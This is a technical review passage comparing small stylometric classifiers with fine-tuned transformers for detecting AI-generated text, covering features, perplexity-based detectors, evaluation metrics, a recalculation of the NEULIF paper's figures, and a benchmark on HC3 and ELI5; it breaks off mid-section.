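# Small feature-based classifiers and fine-tuned transformers as detectors of AI-generated text: accuracy, cost and robustness

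## How the two kinds of detector work

A detector of AI-generated text is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools use detectors on essays, and websites use them on reviews and posts. Researchers usually have detectors label each text as either human or machine, so a machine draft that a person has half rewritten fits neither label. The language model that wrote a text is called its *generator*. The person running a detector normally doesn't know the generator or the prompt (the instruction that a user typed to get the text) and has only the text as evidence.

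Nearly every detector works in two stages. It first gives a text a *score*, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher for text that resembles machine writing. It then compares the score with a *decision threshold* and classifies the text as machine-written if the score is above the threshold and human-written if it is below. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a detector that ranks texts very well will still misclassify many of them if the threshold is badly chosen.

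One of the two main kinds of detector is the *feature-based classifier*, a small model that receives only measurements of the text, such as average sentence length. The other is the *transformer detector*, a large neural network that processes the full text and has already been trained on a large amount of language before developers adapt it to detection. Developers build both by *supervised* training, which means fitting them to texts whose authorship they already know.

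### From a text to a list of numbers

Feature-based detectors start by analysing text with ordinary language-processing software. Aityan, Claster and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features*, used spaCy, a free Python library, to prepare texts for their 68-feature network. SpaCy splits a text into words and sentences, tags each word as a noun, verb and so on, and works out which word depends on which. In "a wet sandwich", for example, both "a" and "wet" depend on "sandwich".

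A further program uses these annotations to compute *hand-crafted features*, which are numbers derived from the text by fixed rules that people chose. Aityan and colleagues took theirs from the package described in *TextDescriptives* (Hansen, Olsen and Enevoldsen, 2023). It calculates the mean, median and standard deviation of word and sentence length, the share of distinct words, eight readability formulas, the average distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the proportion of each part of speech. Much of this is simple arithmetic on counts. *LFTK* (2023), a catalogue of 220 features, separates foundation counts, such as total syllables, from features derived from them, such as syllables per word.

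The number of features varies between studies. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) began with 22, including comma density, the rate of repeated two-word sequences and the frequency of hedging words. They then expanded the set to more than 60, adding, for example, a count of stock phrases like "it is worth noting". In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) computed 284.

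Two short invented passages show what the arithmetic does. One is in the manner of a person telling a story:

> The bus was late. I stood under the shelter with a wet sandwich and a dog that was not mine. Nobody spoke. Then the dog ate the sandwich.

The other is in the manner of a chatbot:

> The bus was late. The passengers waited together under the shelter, and a friendly dog joined them. The delay gave them a pleasant moment together.

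The *type-token ratio* measures variety of vocabulary. It is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The sandwich passage has 28 words. "The" occurs four times, and "was", "a", "dog" and "sandwich" twice each, which leaves 21 distinct words and a ratio of 21/28, or 0.75. Its sentences have 4, 16, 2 and 6 words, so the mean length is 7. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The distances are −3, 9, −5 and −1, and their squares are 9, 81, 25 and 1, which average 29, so the standard deviation is about 5.4. The timetable passage also has 28 words and a mean sentence length of 7, but its sentences have 8, 7, 6 and 7 words. The squared distances average 0.5, so the standard deviation is only about 0.7.

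| Feature | Sandwich passage | Timetable passage |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Mean sentence length | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 97 | 61 |

The last row is a readability score, calculated as 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). Higher scores mean easier prose. The sandwich passage has 34 syllables and the timetable passage has 46.

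Mean sentence length does not distinguish the passages, and their type-token ratios differ by only one word. The standard deviation of sentence length separates them sharply, which fits the common idea that people mix long and short sentences more than language models do. The passages were made up for this example, so they are not evidence about real writing, and 28 words are too few for reliable detection. The type-token ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because writers have to reuse words, so it is only fair to compare texts of similar length.

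Features are scaled before classification because a Flesch score runs to dozens of points while a type-token ratio never exceeds 1, and in many classifiers the larger numbers would otherwise swamp the smaller ones. The usual method is to subtract each feature's mean over the training texts and divide by its standard deviation. If sentence-length deviation averaged 6 in the training texts, with a standard deviation of 3, the sandwich passage would get (5.4 − 6)/3 = −0.2, which is ordinary, and the timetable passage would get −1.8, which means its sentences are unusually even in length.

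The scaled list then goes to a classifier. El Attar and colleagues used one of the simplest, a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results. Aityan and colleagues trained a small neural network that outputs a score between 0 and 1, and set the threshold at 0.5. They also trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that classifies a text by majority vote. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the sentence-length deviation below 3?", that the software derives from a random sample of the training texts.

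### From a text to a fine-tuned transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a network for machine translation. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa, the transformer that appears most often in detection research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. These are built up from single bytes of text, so RoBERTa can encode any text, splitting rare words into several tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard-sized models.

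*Attention* is the operation that lets the tokens affect one another. As *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains it, the new vector at each position is a weighted sum of the vectors at all positions in the text:

c_i = w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + w_in x_n

Here x_1 to x_n are the current vectors, and the network computes the weights w for each text from how well the vectors match. In "the dog ate the sandwich because it was hungry", the new vector for "it" can give a large weight to the vector for "dog". A standard-sized model repeats this over twelve layers, and each token's final vector depends on all the tokens around it.

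The weights inside such a network start out random, and *pretraining* gives them useful values. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) hid 15% of the tokens in a large body of text and trained the network to guess them from the words on both sides. The text needs no labels, so the supply is nearly unlimited. BERT used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design and trained it longer, on roughly ten times as much text.

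Turning the result into a detector requires adding only one layer. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the marker's vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text. The added layer converts the vector's 768 numbers into two, one for "human" and one for "machine", and a standard function turns these into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of "machine" is the score. The added layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with the roughly 110 million that BERT already has.

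*Fine-tuning* then adjusts all the weights, old and new. The developers feed in texts with known labels, compare the network's probability with the correct label, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that label more probable. Baidya and colleagues went through their training texts only once. One of their collections, HC3, pairs human answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, so that the subject matter doesn't reveal the label.

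Fine-tuning will exploit any difference between the human and machine texts in the training data, including differences that have nothing to do with authorship. For example, if all the machine texts in a collection break off in mid-sentence, a missing full stop identifies them perfectly but is useless as a clue elsewhere. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) guards against this by cutting each text at the first sentence end after 150 words. Prompts can cause a similar problem. Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026) point out in *SPADE* that developers usually collect machine texts with a small set of prompts, so a detector may learn traits specific to those prompts and miss text produced with a different one.

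BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, somewhat under 400 English words, and detectors built on them usually discard the rest of a longer text. ModernBERT, from 2024, accepts 8,192 tokens, according to *GovRelBench* (2025), and *Mixture of Detectors* (2025) builds a detector on it. RoBERTa is still the standard point of comparison in work from 2026.

### What each route can and cannot register

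Reversing the order of the four sentences in the sandwich passage, or changing the dog to a cat, leaves every number in the table the same. A feature-based classifier of this kind cannot use meaning, argument or a writer's preferred words unless someone has written a feature for them. A transformer detector can use all of these, and it can pick up a favourite phrase or a habitual way of opening a paragraph that no researcher listed.

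Feature-based classifiers have some advantages. They can compute statistics over a text of any length, so they can use the rhythm of a whole ten-page essay, whereas RoBERTa reads only about the first page. A person can also inspect the features and find, for example, that uniform sentence lengths drove the verdict. Ignoring content may be another advantage. In automatic essay scoring, surface measures such as vocabulary richness carried over well from one essay question to another, and *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests that features insensitive to content may carry over in detection too, though this needs to be tested.

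Simple features may miss something that readers notice. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detection tool would check the result. Judges then compared the pieces in pairs and picked the warned writer's as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. Yet Tabach found no difference between the two groups on any measured feature, including vocabulary, sentence structure and pronoun use. With only 41 documents, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the features, so this is at most a hint.

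### Perplexity, and detectors that need no training

Another group of detectors needs no labelled texts. Most of them rest on *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. One can therefore run a finished text through it and note the probability p_t that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens,

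perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_T) )

If a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Language models write by picking tokens they rate as likely, so their output tends to have low perplexity, even when a different model measures it. Baidya and colleagues ran the HC3 answers through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and found a median perplexity of 44.3 for the human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's. They also used perplexity as a feature, and its variation from sentence to sentence was among the most informative features on their longer list. Computing such a feature requires a language model, which affects the running cost and slightly blurs the line between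 the two kinds of detector.

A detector that relies on perplexity alone can mistake machine-written text for human writing when the request was unusual. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. If a chatbot is asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the reply is bound to look surprising to anyone who has not seen the request, so its perplexity is high. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two closely related language models. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other on the same text. A strange topic raises both numbers, and the ratio stays low if a machine chose the words. Binoculars labels a text machine-written if the ratio is below 0.901, and the capybara text scored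 0.73. Hans and colleagues reported that it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. Researchers now compare trained detectors against it, and it has done much worse on recent test collections.

### How to measure a detector

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human text. Suppose a detector gives five human texts scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.81, and five machine texts scores of 0.78, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97. The machine text scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, all except 0.78 against 0.81, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

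At the usual default threshold of 0.5, the detector labels all five machine texts as machine-written, but also four of the five human texts. The *false positive rate*, the share of human texts wrongly labeled as machine-written, is 80%. The *true positive rate*, or detection rate, is the share of machine texts labeled correctly, here 100%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the shares of human and machine texts labeled correctly, here (20% + 100%)/2 = 60%. It is less misleading than plain accuracy when one class is rare. If 95% of the texts are human, a program that labels every text "human" has 95% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

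*F1* combines recall, the share of machine texts that the detector caught, with precision, the share of flagged texts that were machine-written. With TP for machine texts caught, FP for human texts flagged and FN for machine texts missed, F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). At the 0.5 threshold, F1 is 10/14, or 0.71.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
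| 0.50 | 80% | 100% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 100% | 90% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.85 | 0% | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Every row uses the same scores with a different threshold. AUROC is the same in each row because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

F1 also depends on which class is the target, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* stresses. At the 0.5 threshold, F1 drops from 0.71 to 0.33 if the target is human text instead of AI-generated text. Many papers therefore report *macro F1*, the average of the two scores, which here would be 0.52.

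*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) points out that AUROC can also mislead because it gives equal weight to every possible false positive rate, including rates that no school or publisher would tolerate. It has therefore become common to fix the false positive rate, usually at 5%, and report the detection rate there. A detector can do well on AUROC and poorly on this measure. Jiang and colleagues tested ImBD, a trained detector, on the public collection RAID and got an average AUROC of 0.875 but a detection rate of only 22.8% at 5% false positives, because a minority of human texts scored so high that the threshold had to be set above the scores of most machine texts. They also tested Binoculars, which averaged an AUROC of 0.72 on RAID and 0.73 on another collection, and caught 37% and 33% of machine texts at the same false positive rate. The team had a rival method to promote and deliberately tested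 on unfamiliar material, but these figures are still far below the results of 2024.

Shortening a text reduces the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate more than it reduces AUROC. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) presents a training-free detector and tests it on the same texts cut to different lengths. When the texts were cut from 256 tokens to 64, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and the detection rate at 5% false positives fell from 80% to 40%.

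Even with a 5% false positive rate, more than a third of the student essays a detector flags can be human-written. If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and the detector catches 80% of them, it flags 80 machine-written essays and 45 of the 900 human-written ones.

### When the test texts are unlike the training texts

An *in-distribution test*, the easiest kind for a detector, uses new texts from the same collection and generators as the training texts. In real use, the texts are usually on new subjects, and the generator may be newer than the detector. Researchers call any such difference in subject, style or generator a *distribution shift*.

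The ten invented scores above imitate what often happens under a shift. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on HC3 and tested it on a different set of questions, with answers by Reddit users and by the language model Mistral-7B. AUROC was a respectable 0.876, but accuracy at the 0.5 threshold was only 57%. The average human text scored 0.85. Since the detector got nearly all the machine texts right, it must have classified only about one human text in seven correctly. El Attar and colleagues explain that the scores of both classes move relative to the threshold but largely keep their order. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern in detectors tested on subject areas left out of their training. At a usable threshold, these detectors confidently labelled most of the human texts as machine-written. Adding more training collections did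 not fully fix the problem.

Labelled texts from the new setting could be used to adjust the threshold, but in practice they rarely exist. *SENTRA* (2025), which calls the 0.5 threshold arbitrary, proposes running the detector on web pages from before the release of GPT-2 in 2019, which people almost certainly wrote, and raising the threshold until only an acceptable share of them are flagged. This controls false alarms on old web pages, but a student's lab report or a doctor's letter may score quite differently.

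## A 68-feature network that reports 97% accuracy

In November 2025, Aityan and colleagues published NEULIF, a detector that uses a small network and 68 hand-crafted features. They claim it comes close to the accuracy of transformer detectors and needs far less computing. They give enough detail for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic, and some of their figures don't match when recalculated.

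### The essays and the features

The essays come from "AI vs Human Text", a collection of about 500,000 labeled essays on the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. Aityan and colleagues drew 20,000 at random, half human and half machine, and dropped 29 for which the software could not compute every feature. That left 15,981 essays for training, 1,993 for choosing settings and 1,997 for the final test. The team doesn't name the generators behind the machine essays, so readers can't tell how recent or varied those generators are.

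The 68 features fall into six groups:

- *Descriptive statistics*: the number of tokens, the number of distinct tokens, and the mean and median length of words and sentences.
- *Readability indices*: Flesch Reading Ease and relatives of it, such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which expresses difficulty as a US school year.
- *Syntactic and dependency features*: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the shares of nouns, verbs and adjectives.
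- *Lexical diversity*: the type-token ratio, and the entropy of the vocabulary, which is higher when a text spreads its words more evenly.
- *Cohesion and discourse*: connectives such as "however", and chains of expressions that refer to the same person or thing.
- *Complexity and text quality*: the ratio of clauses to sentences, the depth of the grammatical tree, and errors of spelling and grammar.

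Some items on this list are doubtful. The TextDescriptives package computed the features, but neither Hansen and colleagues' paper on it nor its online guide, *Quick Start*, lists connectives, reference chains or spelling errors. The package measures coherence by comparing the word vectors of nearby sentences. Its quality measures include the proportions of duplicate lines, lines that start with a bullet point and lines that end in an ellipsis. The network probably had less information about discourse than the headings suggest, and some about formatting.

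### The network, layer by layer

Each essay enters the network as a row of 68 scaled numbers, and the first layer is a convolution. A *filter* of width 3 has three weights and a constant. It multiplies three neighbouring numbers by its weights, adds up the products and the constant, then moves one place along the row and repeats. A row of 68 numbers contains 66 such groups of three, so each filter produces 66 outputs, and NEULIF's 128 filters produce 8,448.

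The network rescales these outputs to keep training stable, joins them into one list and passes the list through three *dense* layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit in a dense layer computes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. During training, dropout randomly switches off 40%, 30% and 20% of the units in the three layers, respectively, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. A final unit turns the last 64 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

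| Layer | Numbers it outputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 128 filters of width 3 | 66 × 128 = 8,448 | 128 × (3 + 1) = 512 |
| Rescaling (batch normalisation) | 8,448 | 128 × 4 = 512 |
| Dense, 256 units | 256 | 256 × (8,448 + 1) = 2,162,944 |
| Dense, 128 units | 128 | 128 × (256 + 1) = 32,896 |
| Dense, 64 units | 64 | 64 × (128 + 1) = 8,256 |
| Output | 1 | 64 + 1 = 65 |
| Total | | 2,205,185 |

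The first dense layer holds 98% of the parameters because the convolution expands the 68 features into 8,448 values, each of which needs a weight for each of the layer's 256 units. If the 68 features went straight into the dense layers, the whole network would need only 58,881 parameters.

The total matches the table in Aityan and colleagues' paper, but their introduction gives the count as "less than 105". They presumably meant 10⁵, or 100,000, and even that is 22 times too low. The 25 MB file size they report fits the larger count. At four bytes each, 2.2 million weights take up about 9 MB, and saved models often keep two more values per weight from training, which would bring the file to about 26 MB. NEULIF is still about a fiftieth of the size of BERT. But it has about 138 parameters per training essay, enough to memorise much of its training data, so its accuracy should be judged only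 on unseen essays.

### Results

The network classified 1,932 of the 1,997 test essays correctly (96.7%). It flagged 28 of the 997 human essays, a false positive rate of 2.8%, and detected 963 of the 1,000 machine essays (96.3%). The AUROC was 0.995. Because the false positive rate is based on only 28 errors, the true rate for essays of this kind could easily be anywhere from 2% to 4%.

The team also trained a random forest of 100 trees. They give its accuracy as 94%, 95% and 96% in different places. They count 1,911 correct out of 2,000, which is 95.6%. They say the forest missed 38 machine essays and wrongly flagged 51 human ones, but then the test set would have 1,013 human and 987 machine essays, and they had split it evenly. Swapping the two error counts gives exactly 1,000 of each, so the forest probably flagged 38 human essays and missed 51 machine ones.

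It isn't entirely clear what the forest used as input. Aityan and colleagues refer to the 68 features when they describe its training, but they also write that it used a TF-IDF matrix, which they give as the reason it had three more test essays than the network. TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a text and the fewer other texts contain it. A forest trained on TF-IDF would classify essays by their vocabulary, so it would not test the stylistic features.

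The forest's AUROC of 0.956 was almost certainly computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores, so it can't support Aityan and colleagues' conclusion that the forest separates the classes less well than the network, whose AUROC is 0.995. AUROC computed from verdicts equals balanced accuracy, and the forest's balanced accuracy is (96.2% + 94.9%)/2 = 95.55%, which matches the reported AUROC. The log loss also suggests that the team used verdicts. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. A wrong verdict gives the correct label a probability of zero, which makes −log(p) infinite, so standard software substitutes a tiny number, for which −log(p) is 36.04. With 89 errors in 2,000 essays, the average is 89/2,000 × 36.04 = 1.604, and the paper reports 1.6039. How well the forest ranks essays is therefore unknown.

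### What the error rates mean for a school

Suppose a school runs the network on 1,000 essays, 100 of which were written by AI. At the test error rates, the network would catch about 96 of the AI-written essays. It would also flag 2.8% of the 900 human-written essays, or about 25. About one in five of the 121 flagged essays would therefore be wrongly flagged.

Aityan and colleagues report a precision of 97%, but only for a test set that was half machine-written. Precision falls quickly as cheating becomes rarer:

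| AI essays among 1,000 | Caught | Students wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 482 | 14 | 3% |
| 100 | 96 | 25 | 21% |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 74% |

The risk to a single student also grows with each essay. If errors were random, a student who writes ten essays a year without AI would have about a one in four chance of at least one false flag. But the errors probably aren't random, and a student whose sentences are naturally even in length may be flagged repeatedly while most classmates never are.

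A higher threshold would flag fewer of these students, and an AUROC of 0.995 suggests that the classifier would miss few additional AI-written essays as a result. But Aityan and colleagues publish error counts only at their usual threshold of 0.5, so a school can't calculate the trade-off. The whole calculation also assumes that the school's essays resemble those in the Kaggle collection.

### Earlier detectors of the same kind

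The approach is several years older than NEULIF. Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021), in *Feature-based detection of automated language models*, designed features around the known weaknesses of generators at the time. Generated text was repetitive, so they measured how many word sequences each sentence shared with the previous one. It also lacked coherence, so they tracked which people and things reappeared from sentence to sentence, and in what grammatical role. They then trained small neural networks to separate each generator's output from human text, most of it from the web.

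Accuracy depended heavily on the generator and its sampling method. It was 92.7% on text from the smallest GPT-2 when the model sampled each token from the 40 most likely, and 75.9% on text from the largest GPT-2 when it sampled from its full vocabulary. Accuracy was 77.9% on GPT-3 text and 69.2% on text from Grover, a model that generates news articles.

The detectors failed when the method of choosing tokens changed. The one that scored 92.7% got only 33.8%, worse than chance, when the same small GPT-2 chose from its full vocabulary. A likely reason is that a model restricted to its most probable tokens writes more monotonously than people do, while an unrestricted one writes more erratically, so the differences the detector had learned were reversed.

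*StyloAI* (Opara, 2024) trained a random forest on 31 features. The classifier was 81% accurate on a collection of 55,677 tweets, reviews, how-to articles, news and legal texts. It reached 98% on a second collection, but that one held only 200 texts, 100 by ChatGPT and 100 from Wikipedia. Each round of testing used 20 of these texts, so one mistake changed that round's score by five points. Wikipedia articles are also a narrow sample of human writing, and a detector could do well on this set by recognising encyclopaedic style.

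A contest in the same year allowed a direct comparison with transformers. The Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA) set the task of finding machine-written sentences inside articles that people had otherwise written. As Mollá, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in their *Overview of the 2024 ALTA Shared Task*, all the replacement sentences came from GPT-3.5, and every team faced the same 8,652 hidden sentences from news articles. Joel Thomas, Gia Bao Hoang and Lewis Mitchell entered an ensemble of light models that used style, parts of speech and information theory, under the title *Simple models are all you need*. It came last of four teams:

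| Entry | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 97.2% |
| Fine-tuned BERT (organisers' baseline) | 92.9% |
| Ensemble of light models | 85.5% |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF (organisers' baseline) | 79.7% |

Labelling every sentence "machine" would have scored 62%. The task was hard for stylistic features because a single sentence offers little to measure and has no variation in sentence length. The BERT baseline also had an advantage unrelated to its architecture. It received the sentences on either side of the one being classified, which were good evidence because machine-written sentences appeared in runs. Even allowing for that, the light ensemble made five times as many errors as the winner.

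### Is it near-transformer accuracy?

Aityan and colleagues conclude that NEULIF reaches "near-transformer accuracy at a fraction of the computational cost". Their evidence is a table comparing NEULIF's 97% accuracy with the published scores of five transformer detectors, which range from 91% to 99%. Those scores come from different collections, one in French, and one score is an average recall instead of an accuracy. The team did not train a transformer on the Kaggle essays.

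In the same table, NEULIF leads StyloAI by 16 points, 97% to 81%. But StyloAI's features scored 81% on one collection and 98% on another, so a difference of that size can come entirely from the texts. Aityan and colleagues rightly warn against trusting a score from 200 texts, and suspect overfitting, but they don't consider that a varied collection that includes tweets may be harder to classify than a set of school essays. Opara's comparisons have a similar weakness. They compare scores from cross-validation, where the training and test texts are random portions of one collection, with other teams' scores from a contest that used the same data.

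*ArguGPT* (2023) gives a rough idea of how well a transformer can detect AI-generated essays. It reports that RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on argumentative essays by people and by GPT models up to GPT-3.5, reached 99% accuracy even with less than a tenth of the training data. If the Kaggle essays are about as easy, NEULIF makes roughly three times as many mistakes as a transformer would. They may be harder, in which case 97% is a better result than this comparison suggests. Fröhling and Zubiaga were more careful about comparing results from different texts. They reported that a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 96.6% on texts from the largest GPT-2, against 78.2% for their own best system, but noted that RoBERTa's test texts were all 510 tokens long while many of theirs were shorter.

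Aityan and colleagues state that all their results are in-distribution. They count poor performance on unfamiliar material as a drawback of transformers, but they report no test of their own detector on such material. Experience with GPT-2 gives little reason to assume that feature-based detectors do better.

### Neighbours in an arbitrary list

Convolutions work well on images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. A list of features lacks this spatial structure. The TextDescriptives source code joins blocks of measurements in a loop, so the last readability score may sit next to a measure of dependency distance for no linguistic reason.

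The features within a block have some order. The example output in TextDescriptives' *Scikit-learn Integration* starts with the mean, median and standard deviation of word length, followed by the same three figures for sentence length and then for syllables per word. If NEULIF keeps this order, a filter with the weights 1, −1 and 0 subtracts the median from the mean at the start of each of these groups. This is useful for sentence length, because a mean well above the median indicates a few very long sentences. Two places further on, the same filter subtracts the mean number of syllables per word from the standard deviation of sentence length, which gives a meaningless result. The filter applies the same weights at every position, so the dense layers have to separate the useful outputs from the rest.

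A simple check would be to shuffle the 68 features into a random order, keep that order for every essay, and train the network again. If accuracy stayed at 97%, the original order of the features would have contributed nothing. Aityan and colleagues don't report this check, or a version without the convolution. The network's small lead over the forest doesn't show that the convolution helps, because in each of four trials Fröhling and Zubiaga found a gap of about seven points between a random forest and a neural network with only dense layers. The convolution may do no harm, but it accounts for nearly all of NEULIF's size.

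### Does essay length do some of the work?

Several of the 68 features are raw counts, such as the number of tokens and the number of distinct tokens. If the machine essays in the Kaggle collection tend to differ in length from the human ones, the network can use length to tell them apart. Aityan and colleagues don't give the average length of either class or test the network without the counts.

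The earlier detectors relied on length to some degree. Fröhling and Zubiaga trained separate classifiers on each group of features. For GPT-3, simple counts of characters, syllables, words and sentences reached 67.9%. The same information expressed as ratios, such as words per sentence, reached 52.0%, little better than guessing. In Opara's forest, the number of distinct words was the most important feature, and total word and sentence counts were also in the top ten.

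Length is weak grounds for accusing a student of using a chatbot. Even if a chatbot has a habitual length when the prompt doesn't specify one, a student can ask for 800 words. Removing the counts from the features would not fully solve the problem, because vocabulary measures such as the type-token ratio also depend on length. A cleaner test would be to cut every essay to the same number of words before computing any features and see how much of the 97% accuracy remains.

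### The case for simplicity

Aityan and colleagues argue that simplicity, "when grounded in domain-specific structural insight, can rival complexity". The idea is that linguists and readability researchers have already worked out which properties of writing matter, so a network that starts from those properties has much less to learn than one that starts from raw text. Their result gives this some support, since the network classified 97% of these essays correctly after training on only 16,000 examples, using 68 numbers per essay that contain nothing about its argument.

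The forest takes up 10.6 MB, and the network runs on an ordinary processor in under 100 milliseconds per text. A school could run a detector like this on its own computers and never send a student's work to an outside company. If the school sets similar essays every year and has its own labelled examples, the detector could help a teacher decide which essays to discuss with the student. One in five flags would still be wrong in the example above, so a flag could not justify a penalty.

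NEULIF loses some of the interpretability that simple models usually have. Its inputs are easy to understand, but the network combines them using 2.2 million weights, and Aityan and colleagues name interpretability as its weak point. The natural test of their argument is a still simpler model, such as a logistic regression on the same features. It would need only 69 parameters, and anyone could see which features counted for or against a student.

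## Both families trained and tested on the same texts

Aityan and colleagues had to compare their network with transformer scores that other teams got on other texts. In their March 2026 benchmark, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla used the same training texts and the same test texts for feature-based classifiers, transformers and several other detectors. They then tested each trained detector on a second collection.

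### Two collections and a rule about length

HC3 contains 23,363 pairs of answers, one by a person and one by ChatGPT. The other collection, ELI5, has 15,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, wrote the machine answers in ELI5. Each detector was trained on one collection at a time and tested on both, which gives two results on the same collection it was trained on and two on the other.

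Baidya and colleagues matched the human and machine answers in length to within 20%, so a 100-word human answer has a machine counterpart of 80 to 120 words. The lengths that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, reported when they released HC3 show why this was necessary:

| Part of HC3 | Average human answer (words) | Average ChatGPT answer (words) |
|---|---|---|
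| Open questions | 35 | 132 |
| Medicine | 93 | 210 |
| Reddit (ELI5) | 134 | 195 |
| Finance | 202 | 226 |
| Computing terms from Wikipedia | 229 | 208 |

A program that only counted words would do well on the medical questions. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) warns that a detector trained without controlling for length tends to label long human texts as machine-written.

The bias runs the opposite way in other collections. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tests detectors on Kazakh texts, where shortness had become a sign of machine writing. The detector wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts. Training on texts cut to match the lengths of machine output lowered this rate to 13.2%, while setting a separate threshold for short texts lowered it to 1.3%.

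The 20% rule is fairly loose. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a stricter control, which trims both texts in a pair to the same number of tokens. Under the 20% rule, every machine answer could still be 15% longer than its partner. But a detector gets one text at a time, and answers vary in length from a few dozen words to several hundred, so a 15% difference is a weak clue. The rule probably removes most of the advantage a detector could get from length. Without it, the raw counts of words, characters and sentences in the 22-feature list would have been enough to raise the scores.

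### A giveaway that length matching leaves in place

Another flaw in HC3 is that many of its human answers have a stray space before the punctuation, as in "Same thing for best sellers .", and ChatGPT's answers don't. RoBERTa's vocabulary has a separate token for a full stop with a space before it. In *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), a one-line rule that labels a sentence human if it contains this token gets an F1 of 82.1% on HC3's single sentences, compared with 81.9% for the fine-tuned RoBERTa in Guo and colleagues' paper.

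For similar reasons, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) leaves out HC3's Reddit answers and open questions, because leftovers from web crawling make the human texts trivial to identify. Reddit accounts for 17,112 of HC3's 24,322 English questions, or 70%.

The human answers in the benchmark's ELI5 set come from the same Reddit forum as most of HC3's. Moving a detector from HC3 to ELI5 therefore changes the machine author completely, but it changes the human authors much less than Baidya and colleagues' term "cross-domain" suggests.

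### Four detectors, from 22 features to RoBERTa

The simplest detector worth considering is a random forest of 100 trees that uses the 22 features. The next uses more than 60 features and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. This detector has 400 trees, each up to six levels deep.

Some of the added features measure how perplexity varies between sentences. GPT-2 Small computes the perplexity of up to 15 sentences, and the detector receives the mean and spread of these values and their *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Three sentences with perplexities of 12, 13 and 14 have a coefficient of about 0.06, while perplexities of 15, 30 and 60 give about 0.53. Baidya and colleagues expect more variation in human writing than in text from language models.

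The XGBoost detector needs a transformer, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, about as many as RoBERTa (125 million).

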